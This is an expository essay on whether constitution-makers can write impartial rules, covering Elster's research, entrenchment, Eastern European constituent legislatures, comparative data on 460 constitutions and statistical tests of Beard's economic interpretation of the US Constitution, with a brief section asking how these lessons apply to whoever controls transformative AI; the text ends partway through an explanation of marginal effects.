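# Self-interest of constitution-makers and devices for impartial founding

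## Who writes founding rules, and why their interests matter

A constitution is the set of basic rules that creates a state's institutions, divides power among them and limits what they may do. The people best placed to write one are usually those whom the new rules will favour or restrain, such as party leaders who will fight the next election, legislators who hope to keep their seats, or a president who wants a stronger presidency. Political theorists have long asked whether such people can write rules that are fair to everyone else, and since the 1990s researchers have increasingly compared how founders in different countries behaved.

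The social theorist Jon Elster did much of that research. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), he gives three ways to tell a constitution from other law: it may be called a constitution, it may regulate fundamental matters, or it may be harder to amend than an ordinary statute. A country's laws may meet only some of these tests. New Zealand's constitution meets the first two, but its parliament can change it by ordinary legislation. Israel has no document called a constitution, but its basic laws regulate the parliament, the government and the judiciary, and amending the law on the parliament takes an absolute majority. Elster studies written documents called constitutions, and he often treats electoral laws the same way because they matter so much to political life.

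Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. A constituent assembly is a body that writes or adopts a constitution. Some assemblies meet only for that purpose and then disband. A constituent legislature is an ordinary legislature that also writes the constitution under which it will sit. Presidents, kings and juntas write constitutions too. *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount 2009) presents data on how states adopted 460 of the 899 national constitutions from 1789 to 2005. Executives took part in 51 percent of these processes, though sometimes only by signing the result. In slightly under half of the processes, a single actor did all the work.

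Impartiality means choosing rules without giving extra weight to one's own interests or those of one's group. In *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, Elster (2015) adds that founders should not privilege their own generation, because a constitution also has to serve people who come later. Impartial people can still disagree about whether tyranny or anarchy is the greater danger, or whether it matters more that a parliament mirrors the electorate or that it can sustain a government. Founders depart from impartiality when they choose a rule because it benefits themselves, their party or region, or the institution in which they sit, but not merely because they stand to gain from it. The suffragettes stood to benefit from votes for women, for example, yet Elster knows of nobody who has reduced their demand to interest-group politics.

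### Easy to adopt, hard to amend

Elster, in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making*, argues that impartiality matters more in a constituent assembly than in a legislature because the assembly's decisions are much harder to reverse. Delegates adopt the constitution by simple majority, but amending it typically requires a larger one. In a legislature, a self-serving statute does limited damage because a later majority can repeal it, and a governing party has a reason to hold back because it knows it may soon be in opposition.

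Suppose that an assembly of 100 adopts a constitution by simple majority, and that later parliaments of the same size can amend it only by a two-thirds vote. A party with 51 seats can then adopt a rule that takes 67 votes to repeal. Even if the party shrinks to 34 seats, it can block repeal against the wishes of the other 66 members. Elster calls this a "future tyranny of the minority", and he finds the ambition to create one at the convention that drafted the United States Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787. Gouverneur Morris, a delegate who opposed votes for people without property, wanted to settle the question before such people were numerous. He urged his colleagues to look beyond the present, since the country would soon "abound with mechanics & manufacturers" who depended on their employers for bread.

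*Introducing Constituent Assemblies*, the opening chapter of a volume of case studies, offers an explanation for why assemblies do not also require a large majority to adopt a constitution. Where no constitution is in force, a failed vote leaves the country without one, and parliaments pass budgets by simple majority for much the same reason. Assemblies often keep to a simple majority even when an old constitution still stands, perhaps because nobody wants to fall back on one that works so badly. Some founders have chosen to aim higher, as the West German delegates did in 1949 when they sought an 80 percent majority and reached it. Spain's assembly of 1931 passed a fiercely anticlerical constitution with 53 percent, which the chapter cites as an example of how a narrow victory at a founding can deeply divide a society.

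Making constitutions easier to amend would reduce the problem, but it would also make them less stable, and stability is a large part of the reason for having one. Elster accepts some loss of stability and thinks that founders who care about later generations should allow relatively easy amendment. Many founders have instead made amendment difficult. Jeremy Bentham ridiculed the French assembly that finished its work in 1791 because some 1,200 men had wrangled for two and a half years and then made revision almost impossible, as if they had become infallible on the last day. Holmes (1988) raises the democratic objection to entrenchment in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asking why a minority of citizens should have the power to prevent amendments.

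Entrenchment can also fail. Under *The Articles of Confederation, Article XIII*, in The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution (2024), the first constitution of the United States could not be altered unless Congress agreed and the legislature of every state confirmed the change. Ten years after Congress settled on that wording, the delegates in Philadelphia drafted a replacement that needed the approval of only nine of the thirteen states. Founders who entrench a rule make it harder to change, but they cannot stop a later generation from bypassing the amendment procedure, although few later generations do. The small states won an equal vote in the Senate at Philadelphia by threatening to walk out, and Elster judges that this concession still distorts American politics.

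### Constraints from conveners and ratifiers

An assembly usually has some outside supervision, at least on paper. Whoever convenes it or selects its members may try to dictate its procedure or the content of the constitution. Elster calls these upstream constraints. Downstream constraints come from whoever must ratify the finished text, since delegates have little reason to propose what they know the ratifiers will refuse.

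Philadelphia is the standard example of both. Several state legislatures hesitated to send delegates until Congress had authorized the meeting and limited its scope, according to Teaching American History's *The Two Authorizations of the Constitutional Convention*. Congress did so on 21 February 1787, calling the convention for "the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation" (*Resolution of Congress*, in The Founders' Constitution). Elster says the delegates then ignored their instructions on three crucial points: they wrote an entirely new constitution, sent it for approval to special state conventions instead of the state legislatures, and replaced unanimity with the consent of nine states.

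In *Federalist No. 40*, one of the essays that James Madison and two allies published to win support for the new constitution, Madison considered whether the Convention had the authority to propose it. He conceded that on ratification the delegates had "departed from the tenor of their commission", and added that opponents had hardly pressed this objection, although it was their most plausible one.

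Elster's explanation is that the old regime is almost by definition part of the problem that an assembly meets to solve. If the regime has failed, its instructions carry little authority. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* sets out a more principled argument from Emmanuel Sieyès, the leading theorist of constituent power in the French Revolution. Only an existing institution could bind the assembly, but the assembly's task is to regulate existing institutions, so any institution that bound it would be judging its own case. The American state legislatures are a good example. The new constitution would reduce their power, and they would hardly have accepted it if the delegates had left the decision to them. The delegates' disobedience removed one interested party from the process. But Sieyès's argument frees the assembly from everyone else's interests while leaving its own unchecked, even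 though the delegates too may have a stake in what they decide.

Other assemblies have also resisted those who convened or selected them. In 1789 the French deputies set aside their constituents' instructions on how to vote and on the king's veto. Even under military occupation, the West German delegates of 1948 and 1949 talked the Allied powers out of a referendum and resisted some of their demands for a weak central government. Elster concludes that conveners and selectors "rarely succeed" in imposing their preferences. But a law based on a pact between government and opposition limited what Argentina's assembly could do in 1994, and the Norwegian assembly of 1814 followed the prince-regent's procedural instructions. In 1958 the French parliament ruled out an American-style presidency when it let Charles de Gaulle prepare a new constitution, though he did not want one anyway.

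Ratifiers are harder to ignore because they act last. Their influence brings their own interests into the process, so it does not make a constitution impartial. At Philadelphia, some delegates from states without slavery supported the demands of the slaveholding states because they feared that too few states would otherwise ratify. In 1946, French voters rejected a draft constitution, probably in part because they thought the legislature that wrote it had given itself too much power. That looks like a check on self-dealing, but a recent case in Iceland suggests that ratifiers can also protect their own advantages. A specially elected council drafted a constitution that would have ended the overrepresentation of rural districts, and voters backed it in a consultative referendum. The parliament, whose majority owed something to that overrepresentation, blocked it.

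### Constitutions and crises

Countries rarely rewrite their basic rules when things are going well. Elster lists eight circumstances that lead to new constitutions, among them economic crisis, revolution, defeat in war, the collapse of a regime and liberation from colonial rule. He finds this timing paradoxical, because constitution-makers legislate mainly for future generations, who have no representatives in the assembly, and so ought to work in calm conditions and argue impartially. Turbulent times instead stir up passion and let each side bargain with threats.

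When a delegate from Delaware suggested at Philadelphia that the small states might find a foreign ally, Gouverneur Morris answered that the country had to unite, and that if persuasion did not unite it, "the sword will". In the French assembly of 1789, then sitting at Versailles, radical deputies insisted on roll-call votes, and lists of their opponents circulated in Paris. The resulting fear of the Paris crowds helped to defeat proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto. Horowitz, in *Constitution-Making*, describes a less obvious distortion, the tendency of drafters to write against the crisis they have just lived through. West Germany's founders, reacting to the Nazis and Communists who had between them brought down governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy before Hitler, provided that parliament could remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. Elster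 doubts that the situation in 1949 called for such a rule.

Waiting until a crisis has passed does not help much, because the will to compromise tends to fade with it. Canadian leaders tried in 1990 and 1992 to agree on constitutional change without a crisis, and failed both times. Iceland's process began in public anger over the financial crash of 2008 and weakened as the economy recovered. Elster recommends that a constitution take effect only some time after its adoption, which would weaken short-term and partisan motives, but he concedes that a country in crisis can rarely wait that long.

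His cases come almost entirely from Europe and North America, and even there Sweden replaced its constitution calmly in 1974. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount, who work with worldwide data, think scholars have probably underestimated how often states make constitutions without a crisis. Haste seems to be common either way. The median length of the 148 processes they could date was about ten months.

It is less clear that a crisis makes founders more selfish. Some theorists expect the reverse, arguing that an emergency turns attention to the general welfare and weakens special interests. Elster himself has moved some way towards this view. He once helped to popularize the image of a constitution as something that Peter writes when sober to restrain Peter when drunk. By 2015 he had decided that the opposite was nearer the truth, since most founders have written under the influence of fear, anger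 or enthusiasm. He points out that a sober founder may be pursuing his own advantage, and that strong feeling sometimes overrides self-interest. On the night of 4 August 1789 the French deputies virtually abolished feudalism, many of them giving up their own privileges, though no one designing an assembly could count on this happening. Alexis de Tocqueville attributed it to fear and enthusiasm, in proportions that nobody could determine. Spite also played a part. After a bishop proposed to end exclusive hunting rights, a duke told his neighbours that he would take the bishop's tithe in return, and moved to abolish it.

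### Transformative AI and its controller

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its controller is the person, company or government that decides what the most powerful AI systems do. A controller could set lasting rules for everybody else, as a constituent assembly does, but might need far less consent from others. The delegates at Philadelphia needed nine states to ratify their constitution. In *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, which covers 1900 to 2015, Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer argue that new constitutions are likely to strengthen liberal democracy when they result from an agreement among elites with distinct bases of support. A controller might have no rival elites to reach an agreement with.

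Philosophers and economists have described two conditions that would push founders towards fairness. John Rawls's veil of ignorance is an imagined condition in which people choose principles without knowing who they are in society. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a real condition, the veil of uncertainty, in which people know who they are but cannot predict how a lasting rule will affect them. Practical devices aim for a similar effect through insurance against losing power, rules that obscure who will benefit, selection by lot, and publicity. Most of these devices rely on founders being unsure of their future or answerable to someone else. Could any of them work on people who control transformative AI and know that they will hold the most power?

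## Personal, group and institutional interest in constituent assemblies

Founders may support a rule because they think it is fair, because they stand to gain from it, or because they are afraid or angry. Elster calls these motives reason, interest and passion, a division he takes from the French moralists. Reason here means impartial concern for the public good or individual rights. Passion includes lasting prejudices as well as sudden impulses. In Bulgaria in 1990 and 1991, for example, ethnic Bulgarians controlled the drafting and used it against the Turkish-speaking Muslim minority, adopting some of the most illiberal provisions in the new constitutions of Eastern Europe. Elster divides interest into personal interest, group interest and institutional interest, meaning a body's interest in writing a large role for itself into the constitution.

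Elster thinks personal interest matters least in modern assemblies, although statistical studies suggest it had some influence on the votes at Philadelphia. The most blatant case he knows is the Czech Senate. In 1992 the Czech parliament was writing a constitution for a new republic while the Czechoslovak federation broke up. Abolishing the federation required the votes of Czech deputies in the Federal Assembly, who would lose their seats. The Czech parliament included a Senate in the constitution, which many observers took as an offer of new seats in return for those votes. Once the federation was gone, the members of the Czech parliament broke the promise so that their rivals would stay out of public view, and by 1995 the country had still not elected a Senate. The same drafters required parliament's consent before anyone could prosecute a deputy on any matter, which Elster says in effect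 freed deputies from traffic penalties.

Group interest is far more important than personal interest, and bargaining over electoral law shows it most clearly. Suppose that one party has 40 percent of the vote in every district and two others have 30 percent each. If each district elects only the candidate with the most votes, the largest party wins every seat. Under proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes, it wins about 40 percent of them. Large parties therefore tend to favour single-member districts, and small ones tend to favour proportional representation. After 1989 the Communist and ex-Communist parties of Poland and Czechoslovakia, by then small, insisted on proportional elections. Similarly, parties with a popular presidential candidate want a strong presidency, and their opponents want a weak one, as in Poland in 1921. In federations,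 the member units also bargain. Slovakia had a third of Czechoslovakia's population but secured half the judges on the constitutional court and a central bank chairmanship that alternated each year between a Czech and a Slovak.

The French constitution of 1946 illustrates institutional interest. The parliament that wrote it did its best to enlarge the role of parliament and reduce that of the executive, as the Polish parliament had done in 1921. Since institutions have no motives of their own, Elster explains this behavior by the motives of individual members. Some fear that their party will not renominate them if they break ranks. Others identify with the body they sit in, and he imagines them reasoning, "This must be an important institution since I am a member of it". Even a member who is about to retire may share this need to feel important, since it does not depend on re-election.

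Founders rarely admit that these interests motivate them. Large parties defend majority voting as a source of stable government, and small ones defend proportional representation as more democratic. Elster thinks that talk of the public good can't always be a disguise, because if nobody ever acted for the public good, nobody would gain anything by pretending to.

In a debate at Philadelphia, delegates argued from both interest and principle. Elbridge Gerry wanted to limit the number of new western states so that they could never outnumber the Atlantic ones. Roger Sherman appealed to the delegates' interests, replying that their children and grandchildren might well live in the west. George Mason argued that the delegates should not sacrifice what they knew to be right merely because it might favour states that did not yet exist. Unlike Sherman's argument, Mason's applied even to delegates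 who expected their families to stay in the east.

### Four predictions about constituent legislatures

Every assembly that wrote a constitution in Eastern Europe after the fall of communism was also an ordinary legislature. Elster suspected that institutional interest was the main force behind these constitutions, and he derived four predictions from that hypothesis.

If institutional interest shapes constitutions, a constituent legislature should favour itself over the president, the cabinet and the courts. Elster finds this largely confirmed. By his account only Poland had a strong president, and that office came from the 1989 Round Table Talks between the regime and the opposition, not from a democratic assembly. But Hungary's parliament adopted West Germany's rule on removing a head of government, which strengthens the government against parliament. Most of the new constitutions also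 created strong constitutional courts, which institutional interest cannot explain because no such court took part in the drafting. In *The Elite Threat to Constitutional Transitions*, the legal scholar William Partlett also rates the Bulgarian and Romanian presidents as more powerful than Elster does. Both command the armed forces and have vaguely defined powers to issue decrees, and Romania's can call referendums.

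Elster also expected assemblies to reproduce their own structure. Poland and Romania had two-chamber assemblies and created two-chamber parliaments, while Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria had single-chamber assemblies and kept a single chamber. The Czech Republic is the exception, because its single-chamber parliament created the Senate as an inducement to the federal deputies, so a bargain over personal interest overrode institutional interest.

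Presidents who help draft a constitution can be expected to press for a strong presidency. Lech Wałęsa in Poland and Václav Havel in Czechoslovakia both did so, though Elster doubts that either simply wanted more power. He thinks a strong presidency that could prevent chaos during a difficult transition seemed obviously desirable to them as presidents.

The remaining prediction is that a parliament that writes a constitution will make it easy for parliament to amend, without requiring a referendum or the next parliament's agreement. Only Romania required a referendum. Elster gives this exception little weight, because Romania's parliament could overrule the constitutional court by a two-thirds majority and so change the constitution in practice without anyone else's approval.

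He concludes that the hypothesis explains the machinery of government quite well, while group interest better explains electoral laws. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because it comes from half a dozen countries and he explains several of the exceptions case by case. More seriously, he had no special assemblies in the region to compare with the legislatures, so he could not rule out that a country used to a single chamber would have kept one whoever wrote its constitution.

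### Havel's choice of proportional elections

Elster's best example of founders acting against their own interest comes from the same region. Soon after communism fell in Czechoslovakia, Havel and his advisers in Civic Forum, the movement that had led the opposition, wrote the law for electing the constituent assembly. Havel preferred majority voting in principle, because it lets voters choose individuals instead of parties. It would also have allowed Civic Forum to sweep the elections, as the opposition movement Solidarity had done in Poland in June 1989.

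Havel's group chose proportional representation over majority voting because they wanted all political tendencies, including the Communists, in the first free parliament. One of Havel's close collaborators told Elster that people would see the decision as either the glory or the weakness of the revolution: "we were winners that accepted a degree of self-limitation".

The decision was damaging because it gave Havel's opponents a share in making the constitution, and he had no way to make them use it constructively. Elster judges that the Communists who entered the assembly, especially those from Slovakia, became "constitution wreckers rather than constitution makers". The assembly was already deeply divided over the future of the federation, and no other issue mattered enough for the two sides to trade concessions. The federation broke up in 1992. Even so, Elster still recommends proportional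 elections for constituent assemblies because he thinks they should be broadly representative.

### When interest and reason point the same way

Havel's electoral law is unusually easy to classify because his principles conflicted with his side's advantage. His campaign for a stronger presidency is much harder to classify. If Elster is right that the office seemed plainly necessary to Havel as its holder, then his position shaped his idea of the public good. He could sincerely argue for the common interest and still ask for exactly what a self-interested president would have wanted. Most parties are in the same situation when they argue about electoral law. A large party's leaders may truly believe that majority voting produces stable government, but no one can tell from their speeches or votes whether they would still believe it if the party were small.

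The political scientist Nathan Brown argues that founders act with a "passionate rationality," pursuing their ends efficiently but not always recognizing what those ends are or how to reach them (summarized in Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount 2009, *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*). Miscalculation may therefore explain much of what they do. Louis XVI let parish priests, instead of bishops, represent the clergy in 1789. The Weimar assembly of 1919 adopted proportional voting although it hurt the governing socialists. Both decisions went against the interests of those who made or allowed them, but neither is good evidence of impartiality, because a founder who misjudges his own interest can appear to have set it aside.

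Elster later counted Havel's decision among such miscalculations. That fairly describes what followed, but not Havel's motive, since his group expected to win under majority voting and rejected it for that reason. To tell impartiality from error, one has to know what founders believed when they chose, and the historical record often does not preserve this. Brown's point therefore makes it harder to assign a motive in a particular case, but does not show that the motives are the same.

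By 2012 Elster had qualified his scheme, which had implied that a good process should let reason guide the founders and shut out interest and passion as far as possible. He now wrote that reason must include well-informed beliefs about means as well as impartial ends. Competence has no value by itself, since it also helps extremists and wreckers get what they want, but good intentions do little without it. He allowed that reason may need the help of passion to overcome interest. He also added mental biases unrelated to strong feeling, such as giving too much weight to the first and last speakers in a debate, though he conceded that researchers know little about how these work in large assemblies.

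Elster's most important revision is to accept that groups may sometimes properly argue for their own interests if they allow others to do the same. He still regards personal interest as an undesirable influence on founders. When the interests of Catholics and Protestants diverge, or those of French and English speakers, he sees no well-defined public interest that could override a bargain between them. Farmers and manufacturers may share a public interest, but no procedure reliably identifies it. The designer of an assembly can then try to make the bargaining fair, for instance by setting a time limit so that no side wins merely because it can wait longer. Elster accepts group interest only when delegates reflect the interests of the people they represent. He does not extend this acceptance to the slave states at Philadelphia, whose threat to leave unless the constitution protected slavery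 led to massive and lasting injustice.

### A test on 460 constitutions

Researchers can partly avoid the difficulty of inferring motives by comparing constitutions written by different bodies. If institutional interest is strong, constitutions written by legislatures should give legislatures more power than those written by special assemblies, and constitutions written by executives should give legislatures the least. Ginsburg and colleagues tested this on their sample of 460 constitutions.

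They first identified the body at the centre of each process. They distinguished constituent assemblies that disbanded after finishing their work from constituent legislatures. An intermediate category covered assemblies that voters elected to write a constitution but that then turned themselves into the legislature. They classed a process as executive-centred if an executive adopted the constitution, with or without putting it to a referendum.

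They then measured the legislature's formal power with an index adapted from an existing survey of parliamentary powers. The index has 21 yes-or-no questions, each about whether the constitution grants the legislature a particular power. A constitution that grants all 21 powers scores 1, and one that grants none scores 0. The published averages cover 411 constitutions.

| Body at the centre of the process | Constitutions | Average power of the legislature |
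|---|---|---|
| Constituent assembly | 103 | 0.38 |
| Assembly that became the legislature | 26 | 0.41 |
| Constituent legislature | 178 | 0.37 |
| Executive | 84 | 0.30 |
| Other | 20 | 0.20 |

Legislatures that drafted constitutions did not give themselves more power than special assemblies gave to legislatures. Both kinds of body included about eight of the 21 provisions, and the small difference between them is not statistically significant. Executive-centred processes included between six and seven, which is significantly fewer. The pattern remained after adjustment for the year of adoption, which matters because both drafting methods and legislative powers have changed since 1789.

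Countries do not choose their drafters at random, but Ginsburg and colleagues argue that this strengthens their result for legislatures. A country with a tradition of strong parliaments is likely both to let parliament write the constitution and to give it extensive powers. Constitutions written by legislatures would then give legislatures more power even if the drafters were not self-serving. Ginsburg and colleagues found no such difference, which they call "rather strong exculpatory evidence".

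The same reasoning weakens the case against executives. A country under a dominant ruler is likely to have both a constitution drafted by that ruler and a weak legislature, whatever effect the drafting method has. Military regimes adopted 92 of the 291 constitutions in the sample for which the regime type is known, most often through an executive and a referendum. Still, some executives have protected themselves. In Nigeria, the ruling military council had reserved the final edit for itself, and it removed a clause making participation in a coup a punishable offence on the grounds that the clause was tautological.

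The result does not rule out self-interest in legislatures, for two reasons. The index measures how much power a legislature has, which is relevant to the first of Elster's predictions, but it can't be used to test whether assemblies copy their own structure or make amendment easy for themselves. The lack of difference between the two kinds of body could also mean that both were self-serving. Ginsburg and colleagues point out that members of a special assembly may want a powerful legislature because they expect to sit in it. Such members may also simply believe in representative government.

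In the 2012 version of the study, the researchers merged the assemblies that became legislatures with the constituent legislatures, since members of both probably hoped for a legislative career. Pooled this way, the 2009 figures average about 0.375, against 0.38 for assemblies that disbanded. Both versions conclude that only executive-centred processes show the expected pattern.

### Special assemblies or ordinary legislatures?

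In 1995, Elster concluded from his cases that specially convened assemblies, rather than ordinary legislatures, should write constitutions, and that legislatures should not play a central role in ratification either. Delegates to a specially convened assembly have no institution of their own to strengthen, because the assembly will soon disband. Elster took Philadelphia as the model for both drafting and ratification.

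There are other reasons for the same remedy. Ginsburg and colleagues observe that voters choosing a constituent legislature have to weigh candidates' constitutional views against everything else they want from a representative, and that skill at serving local interests may be a poor qualification for writing a constitution. In 2012 Elster added that the work takes sustained attention. The Philadelphia delegates had only one task, whereas legislative and increasingly executive business constantly interrupted the French assembly of 1789.

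Members of a temporary body also bargain differently, since they have less chance to punish a broken promise later. At Philadelphia the large states accepted equal votes in the Senate on condition that it could neither introduce nor amend bills on taxing and spending, but a later version of the text let it amend them. Elster leaves open whether it is good or bad that such deals are harder for founders to sustain.

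A special assembly addresses only institutional interest, however. Parties still contest its elections, and they will later compete under the electoral law it writes. Spain's constituent assembly of 1931 produced a majoritarian system that favoured large parties. Elster thinks only non-partisan selection of members could avoid such results, and he considers such selection unthinkable today. Members can also continue their political careers after the assembly disbands, unless they bar themselves from the next legislature, as the French deputies did in 1791 at Robespierre's urging.

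Partlett goes further and argues that in post-communist countries the advice was dangerous. He excludes four of 21 countries, Uzbekistan, Turkmenistan, Tajikistan and Azerbaijan, because old Soviet elites controlled the outcome there whatever the procedure. In the other 17, parliaments led the process in 12 and presidents in five: Russia, Belarus, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ten of the 12 parliament-led systems pass his test of democratic government, that power changes hands between competing elites. All five presidents obtained constitutions under which no other institution could check them.

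He argues that rival groups had to negotiate because the parliaments had inherited fixed procedures and often needed a supermajority to adopt a constitution. Poland took until 1997 to replace its constitution, and critics complained about the delay. No party got everything it wanted, but the final text passed by 451 votes to 40. In Ukraine, the president twice threatened to bypass parliament with a referendum but returned to the negotiations each time. The 1996 compromise gave him considerable power but left parliament with meaningful checks. Even the former communists in Romania and Bulgaria, who hurried constitutions through to protect themselves, included safeguards for the losers because they feared losing the next elections.

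In Belarus, a constitution adopted by parliament can be compared with amendments proposed by the president. In 1994 parliament narrowly adopted a compromise constitution. It gave the president substantial powers but did not let him dissolve parliament, and parliament elected the judges of the constitutional court. Alexander Lukashenko won the presidency soon afterwards, and in 1995 the court struck down 11 of his 14 decrees. He told officials to ignore its rulings. In November 1996 he put his own amendments to a referendum, and a few days before the vote he dismissed the head of the electoral commission. The amendments let him appoint most of the court's judges and a third of the members of a new upper house.

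These cases are strong evidence against letting a president bypass parliament by appealing to the people. They are weaker evidence about Elster's remedy, because none of the five presidents used the kind of assembly he recommends. Four relied on referendums. Boris Yeltsin convened a constitutional convention in Russia in 1993, but he appointed its members, and his supporters controlled the debate and kept parliament's drafters out of it. All five processes were led by the executive, and Elster had predicted that presidents would promote strong presidencies.

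Partlett mentions two cases from outside the region that come closer to a test. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's supporters won a majority in a constituent assembly and pushed through a partisan constitution. In East Timor, the Fretilin party dominated the constituent assembly elections and then drafted the constitution in its own interest. Electing the assembly by proportional representation, as Elster advises, makes a party less likely to win a majority of seats with a minority of votes, but it does not prevent a party that most voters support from controlling the assembly.

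Ordinary legislatures can also write constitutions that serve their members' interests. In 2010, Hungary's Fidesz party won enough seats to change the constitution without any other party's consent. The following year it replaced the constitution with one that weakened judicial checks on parliament, and critics accused it of entrenching its own power. Parliament had restrained self-dealing in Poland, where no party could adopt a constitution alone, but not in Hungary.

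## Did economic interests shape the United States Constitution?

Scholars have examined the finances of the Philadelphia delegates in unusual detail, largely because of the historian Charles Beard's *An Economic Interpretation of the Constitution of the United States* (1913). Beard argued that the delegates wrote the Constitution to protect the kinds of property they owned. Historians disputed his evidence delegate by delegate, and since the 1980s economists and political scientists have tested his argument with statistics.

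### Beard's thesis

Beard divided property into realty (land) and personalty (other property, mainly money and financial claims). He argued that four groups whose personalty had suffered under the Articles of Confederation were mainly responsible for the Constitution: people with money to lend, holders of public securities, manufacturers, and merchants and shippers. Small farmers and debtors opposed them.

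Public securities were certificates of government debt, many of them from the Revolutionary War. They traded far below their face value because Congress could not levy taxes to pay them. In February 1787 a French diplomat reported that George Washington had complained of having to sell such certificates at twenty for one. Anyone who bought at that rate would receive twenty times the purchase price if a stronger government paid the debt in full.

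The book's core is a 78-page chapter on each delegate's finances, which Commonplace's *Lionizing the Beard* credits with both the book's popularity and the bitterest attacks on it. Beard drew on Treasury records that nobody had used for this purpose before. He counted at least the following numbers of holders of each kind of property among the 55 delegates, many of whom held several kinds.

| Property | Delegates |
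|---|---|
| Public securities, any amount | 40 |
| Public securities, about $5,000 or more | 24 |
| Money lent at interest | 24 |
| Slaves | 15 |
| Land held for speculation | 14 |
| Trade, manufacturing or shipping | 11 |

Beard concluded that at least five-sixths of the delegates stood to gain personally from the Constitution and that none shared the economic position of small farmers or mechanics. He claimed that the delegates understood what certain groups of property owners needed because they owned the same kinds of property. He did not accuse them of writing the Constitution simply to enrich themselves. In Elster's terms, Beard used evidence of personal interest to support a claim about group interest. An essay on History News Network accepts the criticism that he conflated class, group and individual interests, but finds his overall account coherent.

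Beard connected these interests to particular clauses. Congress gained the power to tax, and Article VI made the old government's debts binding on the new one, so holders of securities could expect payment. Power over commerce let Congress protect American manufacturers and shippers. A national army could put down revolts like the one Daniel Shays had recently led among indebted farmers in Massachusetts. The Constitution also barred the states from issuing paper money and impairing the obligation of contracts, which protected lenders against legislatures that had let debtors pay in depreciated notes. Beard thought the indirect election of senators and the president, and life terms for judges, would keep popular majorities from attacking property.

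The Constitution sets no property qualification for voters or members of Congress, which seems to count against this account. Beard responded by citing the delegates' debates. When George Mason proposed that members of Congress should have to own land, Gouverneur Morris objected that such rules served "the landed against the monied interest". James Madison added that indebted landowners had been responsible for many of the unjust state laws, and that a high requirement would shut out the representatives of people without land. The delegates struck out the word "landed" by ten states to one. The debate supports Beard's explanation of that vote, but his thesis becomes hard to refute if both the presence and the absence of clauses protecting property count in its favour.

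### Brown and McDonald

Robert E. Brown examined Beard's argument chapter by chapter in *Charles Beard and the Constitution* (1956). One of his main objections was that much of the Treasury evidence came from after the Convention, when the new government was exchanging old certificates for new ones. Beard's entry for Roger Sherman, for example, dates from 1792, and one for Hugh Williamson from December 1791. A delegate who bought his securities after 1787 had no stake in them when he voted at Philadelphia. Beard had somewhat better evidence for Caleb Strong, who in 1791 exchanged certificates issued no later than May 1787, but the date of issue does not show when Strong acquired them.

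Brown also argued that many delegates had far more wealth in land than in personal property. For example, the 1799 inventory of Washington's estate that Beard reproduces lists about $267,000 of land and town property but only $6,246 of United States securities. Beard put Washington's whole fortune at $530,000, so the securities made up little more than one percent of it.

Brown argued more broadly that most free men in 1787 were farmers who owned land and could vote. Clauses protecting property therefore served most of the electorate and were not evidence of a scheme by a small class. This is a good reply to Beard's picture of a large propertyless mass shut out of politics. It is less convincing on the public debt, because a farmer who owned land but no securities would be taxed to pay the people who owned them.

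In *We the People* (1958), Forrest McDonald did more of the research that Beard had called for, reconstructing the economic interests of the delegates to the Philadelphia convention and the state ratifying conventions. He found that agricultural land was the most common and most important form of property among the men at Philadelphia. About a quarter of them had voted in their state legislatures for paper money or debt relief, measures that Beard thought they had come to stop. McDonald concluded that there were many competing interests instead of two opposed blocs.

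Some of the difficult cases are in Beard's own lists. Three delegates stayed until the end of the Convention and refused to sign the Constitution: Elbridge Gerry, Edmund Randolph and Mason. Beard placed Gerry and Randolph among the larger holders of public securities, along with John Lansing, who left early and opposed ratification. In a footnote, Beard called such refusals a minor detail and said that Lansing, Mason and two others had definite economic reasons for them, but did not mention Gerry or Randolph there.

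In 1968 the historian Richard Hofstadter compared Beard's reputation to "an imposing ruin". Brown and McDonald had shown that the delegates were not a united group of financial investors. But owning securities or slaves could still have affected how delegates voted, since an interest can make a vote more likely without determining it.

### Reconstructing the delegates' votes

In *Economic Interests and the American Constitution* (1984), the economists Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt presented what they called the first rigorous statistical test of Beard's thesis. They needed to know how each delegate had voted, but the Convention met in secret and recorded only a single vote for each state, decided by a majority of its delegates present.

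Researchers therefore infer individual votes from speeches, motions and delegates' notes. They can sometimes deduce the remaining votes from the state's vote. Suppose three delegates from a state were present, the state voted yes, and one of the three had spoken firmly against the motion. The other two must have voted yes, because otherwise the state would have voted no. If all three had kept silent, the yes vote would show only that at least two of them supported the motion.

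The early statistical studies all used the same 16 roll calls. Later studies covered more votes but had less information about each. *Delegate Votes on 28 Motions at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787* (Dougherty and Heckelman 2009) recovered the votes of about 60 percent of the delegates present, or roughly 25 of 42 on an average motion. *Delegate Positions on All Substantive Roll Calls at the United States Constitutional Convention, 1787* (Dougherty and Heckelman 2016) contains 5,121 positions on 620 motions, just over eight per motion, and some of these are preferences rather than votes. The positions of delegates who spoke often are easier to determine than those of silent delegates, and frequent speakers may also have cared more about the outcome, so the recovered votes are not a random sample.

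In *Voting for a founding*, Pope and Treier rely less on inference by analysing every recorded state vote from the first two months, along with some individual votes. The state votes are known with certainty, but each combines the choices of several delegates.

### What a marginal effect means

McGuire and Ohsfeldt assumed that a delegate's votes might depend on his own interests, his constituents' interests, and his beliefs. Their measures of personal interest included ownership of slaves, public and private securities, and western land. For constituents' interests, they used measures such as the extent of slaveholding and the distance from navigable water, which indicates how closely an area was tied to trade. They used characteristics such as age and ancestry as rough stand-ins for ideology.

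Their method estimates how the probability of a yes vote changes with each characteristic while the others stay the same. The marginal effect is the change in probability that goes with a small change in one characteristic. In a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no choices, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of the delegate's characteristics. If a characteristic has weight b, its marginal effect is b × p × (1 − p).

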